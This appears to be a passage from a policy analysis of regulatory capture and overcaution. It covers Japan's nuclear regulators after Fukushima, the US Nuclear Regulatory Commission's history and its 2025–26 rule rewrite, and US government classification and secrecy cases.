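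The footnote's definition fits the evidence less well than the main finding does. It makes the industry the only beneficiary, but by NAIIC's own account the regulators also had much to gain from delay. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires proof that the special interest caused decisions to shift away from the public interest. NAIIC does not separate the delay caused by TEPCO's pressure from the delay caused by the regulators' reluctance to admit they had been wrong. Its evidence establishes that such a shift lasted at least eighteen years, but not that the utilities could have achieved it if the regulators had had no mistakes of their own to hide.

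### What the other inquiries concluded

| Inquiry | Evidence | Why Japan was unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Almost 800 interviews, closed hearings, no power to compel | TEPCO planned badly for a crisis; regulators lacked size, knowledge and authority |
| Diet (NAIIC) | 1,167 people, public meetings, right to demand documents | Regulators and utilities colluded |
| Private foundation | More than 300 interviews; TEPCO's top executives refused | A "safety myth" dating from the 1950s; weak regulators with unclear duties |
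| TEPCO | About 600 employees, company records | Nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami |

The other three inquiries rejected TEPCO's explanation, and after a public outcry the company withdrew much of it in late 2012 and early 2013. A Carnegie Endowment study also concluded that the accident was preventable because following international best practice could have led TEPCO and NISA to predict a massive tsunami.

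The cabinet's inquiry challenges NAIIC more seriously. It blamed weak organisation and poor preparation, and said almost nothing about close ties between officials and utilities. If it was right, Japan mainly needed more and better inspectors, and moving them to a new agency would achieve little. The private inquiry stressed the safety myth, the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Officials who believed this would neglect evacuation drills in good faith, but both the private inquiry and NAIIC found that officials also avoided drills for fear of alarming the public.

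These explanations overlap. NAIIC itself named lack of expertise as a cause of capture, since an agency that cannot do its own calculations has to rely on the operator's. But incompetence cannot explain the 1992 request or NISA's silence about earthquake work it knew was unfinished. Lukner and Sakaki note that the cabinet's inquiry left open why NISA was so sure that no reactor containment would fail. The inquiry nevertheless recommended separating the regulator from the promoters of nuclear power.

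In his foreword to the English summary, Kurokawa also called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to obedience, reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. The argument in the Japanese preface is narrower and concerns institutions. It cites one-party rule, promotion by seniority and lifetime employment, as well as the mindset of people who took them for granted.

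Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to answer for it. The objection is a good one. The standard examples of capture are American, and an agency would probably behave similarly in any country if it were housed with an industry's promoters, dependent on that industry's engineers and embarrassed by its own past approvals. Habits of deference may have made Japanese insiders slower to speak up, but NAIIC made no international comparison that could show this.

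### The reform of 2012

In September 2012 Japan abolished both regulators and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, but by law it makes its decisions independently. Existing reactors must now meet new safety standards, and an old approval no longer exempts a plant. The NRA can therefore order improvements without admitting a mistake, which weakens the motive that held back the earlier regulators.

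The law also forbids the authority's staff to transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power. Officials who expect to return to METI have a reason to please it, and this "no-return rule" was meant to remove that incentive. NAIIC had asked for a rule without exceptions, but the law allowed exceptions in special cases for the first five years. The rule does not stop METI officials from moving to the authority, and by 2022 former METI officials held the three highest posts on its staff.

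Legislation could not as easily provide independent experts. Late in 2012 the authority disclosed that four of the six members of a team setting its safety standards had taken money from utilities or reactor makers. One, a professor at Nagoya University, had received 27 million yen (about $339,000) over three years, according to Arab News. The payments were legal, and a country whose reactor research depends on industry grants will have few specialists without such ties. Sakiyama complained that the first commissioners had taken office before the Diet approved them.

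### Reactor lifetimes and the refusal at Tsuruga

After the accident Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. The government later wanted more nuclear power, and in 2023 the Diet changed the rule. Time that a reactor spends shut down for safety reviews or under court orders no longer counts towards the 60 years, so some reactors may run beyond that age. METI now decides on extensions. The NRA keeps the power to stop an unsafe reactor and must review plants once they reach 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

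The authority's commissioners approved their part of the plan in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did nothing for safety. He also objected that the longer a careful review lasts, the older the reactor will be when it runs. A colleague who voted in favour complained that outside deadlines had rushed the discussion. The authority's staff had met METI officials about the change several times in 2022, before the commissioners formally took it up, and the public learned of these meetings only through a leak.

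Supporters had a reasonable case, since a reactor's age is only a rough guide to its condition and regular inspections may catch more than a fixed limit does. The NRA had also maintained since 2020 that how long Japan uses its reactors is a matter of energy policy for elected politicians to settle. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the NRA was captured. The private meetings are more troubling, because NAIIC had recommended that the new regulator keep and publish minutes of its dealings with bodies that promote nuclear power. Still, Ishiwatari could dissent in public and have his reasons reported, whereas NISA had left no record of its tsunami discussions.

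In November 2024 the authority refused permission to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan, its first refusal under the post-accident standards. The authority could not rule out that an active fault ran beneath the reactor building, and Japanese rules forbid building important safety equipment over one. During the review it had also discovered that the operator, Japan Atomic Power Company, had rewritten geological records. The company disputed the finding about the fault and said it would gather more data and apply again. The authority applied a published standard and gave its reasons, and it ruled against a company that the big utilities largely own. A critic could still suspect that it refused a safe reactor, because it is hard to prove that a fault is inactive.

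### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant is on the central Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down at the government's request in 2011 and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. To restart them, it had to calculate the strongest shaking that might occur at the site. Chubu told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the set closest to the average as its "representative wave".

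Outside lawyers found that the operator's staff had worked in the opposite order, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The staff first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest simulations average 1,000 gal. An engineer who prefers 850 can keep running the model, save 19 results that average about 850 and discard the rest. A reviewer who sees only the final 20 will find that the chosen wave is close to their average, and would need the discarded runs to detect the trick.

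The lawyers found improper conduct, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Employees had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In September 2026 Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw its applications to restart the Hamaoka units.

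These findings do not suggest that the NRA wanted the false numbers, whereas the Nuclear Safety Commission had wanted the composition in 1992. Chubu deceived the regulator, which an operator can do when it has an information monopoly, meaning that it alone holds the facts needed to judge a decision. Legal independence does not remove that monopoly. NAIIC found that utilities were already covering up small accidents before 2011, when they could still soften the rules, so losing that ability does not explain why they began to deceive regulators.

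On 1 December 2026, Japanese media reported that the authority's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and judged that it could have led to a major safety incident. Zhang (2026) reported for Xinhua that officials expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the year.

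## The United States nuclear regulator

The United States separated reactor licensing from the promotion of nuclear power in 1975, 37 years before Japan abolished NISA. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors, while other agencies promote them. Critics have still accused the NRC of being too lenient with reactor owners and of stifling them with regulation, and the White House has been remaking the agency since 2025.

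### One agency for promotion and safety

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the country's nuclear weapons work and research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It also gave the commission a dual mandate to encourage companies to build reactors and to decide whether those reactors were safe.

The conflict surfaced in 1956, when a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission, which had been urging industry to build such reactors, kept the advice from the public and issued a construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee by law and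 making its reports on reactor applications public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident injured nobody.

By about 1970 reactors had grown so large that engineers no longer trusted the containment building to hold in a full meltdown. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would pour water onto an overheating core. When government engineers tried this on a small model in Idaho, most of the water never reached the core. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and gave questions about emergency cooling low priority. At public hearings that opened in 1972, critics showed that several of the commission's own experts doubted its cooling rules.

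Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Research and promotion went to what later became the Department of Energy, and licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had five commissioners with fixed terms, at most three of them from one party. Under the statute, a president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Distrust of the old commission was one reason for the split. Another was that after the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency, partly because it might approve plants faster. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC, so the reform mainly changed whom they answered to.

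### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 workers at a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. A tube that cracked all the way round could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then set the order aside and agreed to let the plant run until 16 February.

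The inspection found cracks. In March, workers also discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving a hole about the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's risk of core damage over the preceding year had been about 6 in 1,000, compared with the agency's goal of 1 in 10,000.

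The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The staff had also, in effect, demanded proof that the plant was unsafe, although the owner was supposed to give reasonable assurance that it was safe. Cost should have had little place in the decision, because the law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court had held in 1987 that the NRC may weigh cost only for improvements beyond that standard.

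Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding and defended the staff's judgement that a few more weeks carried little risk. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the company's earlier inspections. In 2006 it admitted that employees had done so knowingly, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. As at Hamaoka, the operator held facts that the regulator needed. That excuses the staff for missing the hole, but it does not rebut the inspector general's finding, since the staff had drafted the shutdown order because of the suspected cracks alone.

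Official findings that regulators gave weight to a company's costs are rare, and a charge of capture needs such evidence. But this finding concerns one decision about one plant, and capture means a lasting shift. FirstEnergy also did not gain from the favour, because the plant stayed shut for two years and the company faced about $600 million in repair and replacement power costs. Bernstein was right that no firm wants an unsafe reactor, but a firm facing a costly shutdown may persuade itself that the reactor is safe to run for a few more months.

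### Slow reviews and hourly fees

Critics also accuse the NRC of the opposite, protecting itself by approving almost nothing. When Donald Trump ordered its reform in 2025, he pointed out that 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation.

NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, is better evidence for the complaint than that count. It spent more than $500 million preparing an application of about 12,000 pages. NRC staff began reviewing the application in 2017 and approved the design in 2020, and the commission certified it in 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version and had to apply again. Few newcomers can afford this. When a reactor isn't built, a coal plant may keep running, and the NRC is never held responsible for the deaths caused by the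 plant's smoke.

The count of reactors is weaker evidence because companies stopped ordering them for other reasons. Electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC licensed the two reactors in Trump's count, at Vogtle in Georgia, within four years of the application. Building them took another eleven or twelve years and cost more than $30 billion. The NRC also licensed several other large reactors that their owners never built. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of the rise.

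Critics also blame the way the NRC earns its money. It charges applicants by the hour, at a little over $300 in recent years, and Trump accused it in his order of prolonging reviews to maximise fees. This is unlikely because, as the NRC explains in its plans for the fee rule, Congress sets its budget and the agency must collect nearly that amount, apart from some excluded activities. Hourly charges cover part of the total and annual fees on licence holders cover the rest. If a review takes 100,000 hours when 50,000 would have been enough, the applicant pays about $15 million more, other licence holders pay about $15 million less, and the NRC's income stays the same.

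So hourly fees give the NRC little reason to be slow, but also no reason to be quick, since the applicant pays for every extra question. Congress cut the rate for advanced reactors by about half in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also announced fixed caps on its service fees, which Trump had ordered. A cap gives managers a reason to finish on time. It could also discourage further questions about a problematic design, because someone other than the applicant must pay for work above the cap. Industry money also supports the US drug regulator, but on different terms.

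### Direction from the White House

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, to decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application and to reconsider its radiation standards. The aim was to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The White House cited none of the three statutory grounds for removal. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. The NRC had already lost another protection. Until 2025 the White House office that reviews federal regulations did not review independent agencies' rules, but under an order issued that February the NRC must submit its rules there, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)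 Tracker* (2026). The Alliance, which campaigns for more nuclear power, gives these reasons for the old exemption: reactor rules need highly specialised knowledge, mistakes can have severe consequences, rules that change with politics could seriously affect critical infrastructure, and the public needs to trust the decisions.

Congress also contributed to the changes. It passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities in both parties, directing the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In 2025 the Senate confirmed two commissioners, Douglas Weaver and Ho Nieh, a former NRC official who had gone to work for the utility Southern Nuclear. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), a senator noted that both had received bipartisan support. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026.

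Nieh told an energy conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation" from what the country needs. He said the agency agreed with the administration about speed and was not compromising safety (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Reviews have become quicker. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, two years after it applied.

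The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has published the fullest account of the rewrite's scale, a letter to Nieh dated 18 September 2026. In it, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. The agency had also reorganised itself and revised how it inspects reactors. Murray and Kaptur supported efficient regulation but doubted that anyone had assessed the combined effect of so many changes. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that one proposal on reactor licensing ran to 553 pages.

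Some of the new rules are easy to defend. One sets timetables of about a year for most hearings at which opponents contest a licence, and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that hearings used to take years. Hearings will now start while staff are still reviewing the application, which saves months but may force opponents to argue before they have seen the staff's findings.

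Another rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the energy and war departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify how their design and site differ from those tested. The NRC still judges safety for itself. Repeating a sound test wastes money, but the Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, so its data need the same scrutiny as a company's.

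### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

The most disputed proposal, published on 15 July 2026, concerns routine radiation exposure. US rules limit the dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive in a year. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. For example, an operator should install a cheap shield if it would halve a dose that is already legal.

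ALARA is based on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. But Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that below a few hundred millirems, researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires operators to take set precautions as workers' expected doses approach the limit.

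Nieh's defence is that "reasonably" has no clear end point. He told reporters that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the limits would stay the same (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He expected little change at existing plants but thought designers of small reactors could work faster once they knew exactly what the NRC required. The agency also argued that its limits are well below doses linked to health effects.

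The limits may be less fixed than this suggests. Murray and Kaptur wrote that the proposal would let some workers' doses be averaged over several years, so a low year could offset a high one. It would also let operators request higher dose limits for the public in certain circumstances. Pappas warned that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now.

If 10,000 workers each received an extra 100 millirems a year, and risk is proportional to dose, the standard estimate of about a 5% added risk of fatal cancer per sievert implies roughly one extra death for every two years of exposure. That is small compared with the possible benefits of more nuclear power, and it could be zero if low doses are harmless. Unlike most false approvals, a radiation limit that is slightly too loose would leave only a statistical estimate of the harm, because no one could identify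 the victims among the thousands of workers who would get cancer anyway.

### A smaller role for the outside experts

Trump also told the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel the Atomic Energy Commission ignored in 1956, to the minimum the law requires. A rule published on 17 November 2026 implements this instruction. The committee will focus on safety issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", will need the commission's approval to start general reviews and will no longer examine every licence renewal. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

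Gayed (2026) welcomed the rule in the investor newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* and argued that the panel had become a second regulator that rechecked the staff's finished work. The panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, also endorsed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

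The savings on renewals look trivial. Gayed reports 87.5 hours and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals. His other figures imply a rate of roughly $220 an hour, which brings the total to about $42,000 per renewal. A large reactor earns that in an hour or so. Delays to renewals also cost little, because a reactor may keep running past its license's expiry date if its owner applied at least five years ahead. The case for sparing the panel's time is stronger for new designs, where a delayed permit holds up construction.

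Congress may go further. In July 2026, Democrats objected to a bill that would limit the committee's independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

### What the NRC has published, and what its staff can record

The sharpest complaints about secrecy have come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the reforms to succeed. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the group's president, Judi Greenwald, praised many of the proposals for making licensing more efficient, but also asked the NRC to publish the papers that staff send to the commissioners, release the commissioners' votes and explain what its rulemaking steering committee does.

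The alliance had already asked for a public meeting where the commissioners would discuss the whole rewrite. In July Nieh (2026) replied that the commissioners had planned one but had chosen staff-led meetings on each rule instead. In August Nieh (2026) refused Murray's request for more time to comment on the radiation proposal, saying that 45 days was enough. He pointed to a public meeting and supporting documents the agency had put online.

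The September letter asked for the written objections of NRC staff, which are more revealing. The agency has two procedures for these. An employee who has to sign off on a document can file a *non-concurrence*, which the managers responsible must answer in writing before they issue the document. An employee who thinks an established position is wrong can submit a *differing professional opinion*. A panel examines it, a senior official decides, and the employee may appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the second procedure to argue that newly assessed faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The NRC rejected the argument in 2014, but it had to give reasons and later released the file.

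Neither procedure gives an employee a veto, and people who fear for their careers may not use them. Congress could therefore conclude little from a lack of objections, but it could learn a great deal from many detailed objections that received cursory replies. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC to provide all such filings on the rewrite within 15 days, along with management's answers and the commissioners' votes. The NRC does not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

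### Capture, correction or democratic control

Much of the rewrite of the NRC's rules is consistent with a correction for excessive caution. NuScale's experience is good evidence that licensing cost too much, and Congress had called for faster reviews before Trump returned to office. If the NRC was too cautious because it would take all the blame for an accident but got little credit for clean power, then raising the level of risk it accepts serves the public.

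Elected politicians are also entitled to decide how much risk the country accepts in exchange for electricity, but they include Congress as well as the president. Congress gave commissioners fixed terms and protection from dismissal so that no president could direct the agency alone. The term "democratic control" hides the difference between the faster schedules, which rest partly on a statute, and the pressure to drop ALARA and the removal of Hanson, which came from the White House.

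The evidence for industry capture is weaker. Reactor developers stand to gain, and Nieh came from a utility, but Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require evidence of what the companies did to obtain these changes and whether the changes would have happened without them. The better-supported worry is political. Nieh wrote to the alliance about a shared interest in speeding the "deployment and expansion of nuclear technologies", which is close to the promotional duty that Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

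The NRC's reasons, and when it gave them, would help distinguish these explanations. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to stop relying on the proportional model of radiation risk, because it still considered the model a sound basis for its rules. If staff papers from 2025 and 2026 cite new research that changed the staff's minds, the ALARA proposal is a correction. If they cite only the order, the NRC was obeying it, and the proposal's merits remain untested. It would suggest capture if the NRC adopted company-supplied drafts over staff objections, or approved politically favoured developers faster than rivals whose designs carried the same risk.

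An agency correcting its own errors would loosen rules where the risk is small and tighten them where it had been lax, as it was at Davis-Besse. A rewrite of the rules in which every change favours the applicant would be harder to explain as error correction.

Murray and Kaptur also asked which results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped, and requested ten years of workers' dose records as a baseline. Those records are the only practical way to learn whether doses gradually rise after the NRC drops ALARA. The same proposal would change how operators monitor and report doses, so the NRC would need to keep the old and new figures comparable.

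## Government secrecy and the classification of information

In government secrecy, the dangerous capability is knowledge, such as how a weapon works or who is spying on whom, and a false refusal is a needless secret. The decision to classify a document also hides the evidence for judging that decision. As a result, people who challenge official secrecy often cannot name the documents they want, unlike Murray and Kaptur, who could name the papers they wanted from the NRC.

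### Who may classify, and on what test

American presidents have set most of the rules for classification by executive order. The current order, Executive Order 13526, dates from 2009. It allows only the president, the vice-president and officials they authorize to make an *original* classification, the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies handle secrets. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports 1,661 officials with original classification authority that year.

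The official must be able to identify or describe the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is damage to national security, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information are supposed to leave it unclassified.

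Very few classification decisions involve this test directly. Anyone with a security clearance who quotes or summarises a secret must carry its marking over to the new document, which is called *derivative* classification. Agencies reported about 15.6 million classification decisions in 2004, of which 351,150 were original and the other 98% derivative, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. Derivative classifiers rely on guides written by the original classifiers, and ISOO found fault with eight of the nine guides it examined in 2024. It also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected. Most of the errors were clerical, such as a missing list of sources, so the figure does not measure how many documents should have been public.

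Records of historical value are supposed to lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, which an interagency panel must approve.

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" until the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it or describe any harm. The government reads the rule as covering private citizens too. Under that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from public textbooks could not legally publish it.

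### Blame for leaks, none for needless secrecy

Officials risk far more by disclosing secrets than by classifying information needlessly, although the order allows sanctions for both. Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman who posted secret documents on the chat service Discord, received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. Punishment for needless secrecy is so rare that J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, tried to bring about a case himself. Prosecutors had charged Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), with keeping secret papers at home, including an email congratulating colleagues on a successful meeting. After the felony charges collapsed in 2011, Leonard filed a complaint against the people who had classified the email, but it led to no punishment.

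An official deciding whether to mark a memo Secret has roughly the same incentives as the gatekeeper in the first section's model, which refuses too much because it takes all the blame for harm and gets little credit for benefits. Historians or voters who learn something from an unmarked memo will never know which official to credit. Marking the memo also takes less effort than working out whether it needs to be marked.

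There are few good estimates of the resulting overclassification. A senior Pentagon security official told a House hearing in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Erwin Griswold, as solicitor general, asked the Supreme Court in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. Both officials had reason to defend the system, so their statements are stronger evidence than a critic's, but neither had systematically sampled the documents.

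### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued for negligence and asked for the official accident report. The Air Force refused. Its lawyers told the court that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

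The trial judge offered to read the report privately to decide whether it should stay secret. When the government refused, the judge ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000. The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three in 1953. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges must decide for themselves whether the circumstances suit a claim of secrecy, but should not insist on seeing the document if there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military matters. None of the justices read the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

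Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through the internet in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it would have been excellent evidence of negligence. The investigators had concluded that the aircraft was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not made modifications that had been ordered to reduce the risk of an engine fire. They also noted that the civilians had not been properly briefed on emergency procedures.

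The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud, and lost. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the Air Force's statements could be read as truthful, because in 1948 even routine details about a B-29 and its mission might have been useful to an enemy. The Air Force had also offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything that was not secret. So nobody has proved that officials meant to hide their own negligence. But the Supreme Court had accepted the word of the party being sued and provided no way to discover a false claim. The government has since relied on *Reynolds* in much larger matters, including a suit by Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had abducted and tortured him. The courts dismissed his suit in 2007 without hearing the evidence.

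### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from encyclopaedias, published papers, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even if each fact was public, Morland's combination of them was Restricted Data.

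Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction, reasoning that a wrong decision against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech for a time, while a wrong decision against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. In the earlier model, a large enough harm H reduces the acceptable risk almost to zero, so the gatekeeper wins every case. The weak point in this argument is the probability of harm, since the article would have added little to a country's chances of building a hydrogen bomb, which also requires a working fission bomb, nuclear materials and many engineers.

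While the case was on appeal, a researcher for the defence found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the public library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article after a delay of about six months. As Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, this is still the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets. No higher court ever ruled on it, and the rule remains in force.

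### The dispute over cryptography

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American communications. In the 1970s, computer scientists outside government began inventing strong codes that were likely to make banks, businesses and private citizens safer, but also to make the agency's eavesdropping harder.

The NSA had already advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted for civilian use in 1977. Critics thought its 56-bit key was short enough for the agency to find by brute force. A machine built for under $250,000 bore out this concern in 1998, when it found a key in less than three days. Critics also wrongly suspected the agency of planting a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. After academics rediscovered a powerful method of attack around 1990, it emerged that IBM and the NSA had known of it in the 1970s and had chosen the tables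 to resist it. Secrecy had kept outsiders from distinguishing the agency's good work from its self-interest.

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that publishing cryptography might break arms-export law. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, one of them a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew both after an outcry. Justice Department lawyers advised that same year that using the export rules to control scientific publication was unconstitutional. The NSA then persuaded many researchers to send it their papers voluntarily before publishing. It asked for few changes, and public cryptography research kept growing.

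The dispute then moved to software. Until the late 1990s companies generally needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the law treated as a munition, and could readily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. A graduate student cracked one such key in three and a half hours in 1997. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys, but few people bought it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that the licensing rules restrained speech. He won in two courts, though the second withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing.

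The NSA had a public-interest reason to resist wider use of encryption, since the country benefits from good intelligence. It also had a conflict of interest, because every refusal helped its own work while other people bore most of the harm from weak encryption. The agency's supporters often argued that critics would think differently if they knew what it knew. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, rejected this argument. It concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without classified information and that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

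### Secrecy as regulation

A year later a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Like other regulators, agencies tend to impose too much secrecy. Citizens can read an ordinary regulation and complain about it, but they cannot know the extent or content of a secret one. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as assets and trade them with one another instead of sharing them.

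This is close to Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau, except that a secret costs the agency that creates it almost nothing. infoDOCKET (2018) reported an official estimate that classification cost the government $18.39 billion in a year. Even the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has trouble checking such figures. Agencies' reported spending on security-clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the spending itself or the accounting had changed.

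The commission's members, from both parties, unanimously recommended creating a national centre for declassification and replacing the executive orders with a statute that would require weighing the public's interest in disclosure. Obama's 2009 order created the centre, but Congress has not passed the general statute. One later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023), would have set up a new system by law, but an executive order still defined the rules in August 2026.

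### What the appeals panel releases

Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses twice, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House. The CIA joins them for cases involving its own secrets.

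In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and six in part (79% in total), and kept seven secret. In earlier decades it also released at least part of a clear majority of the documents it reviewed. All the members work for the government, and most represent departments with secrets of their own. But they did not create the secret in question and would not be embarrassed by it, which seems to make a considerable difference to their decisions.

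The panel's 79% release rate can't be applied to all secrets, because the documents it reviews are not a random sample. Appeals come largely from experienced researchers, as LLRX's *Unlocking History* describes, and these researchers can often guess from a title and date which documents no longer need protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that an archive holds 1,000 old classified documents and that 100 of them no longer need protection. If researchers appeal 30 documents and guess right about 24, the panel will release 80% of those appealed, although only 10% of the archive should be open. The panel also picks cases by several factors instead of taking them in order. Finally, the documents are old. One recent release concerned Laos in 1961, and a paper that is harmless now may have been rightly secret then.

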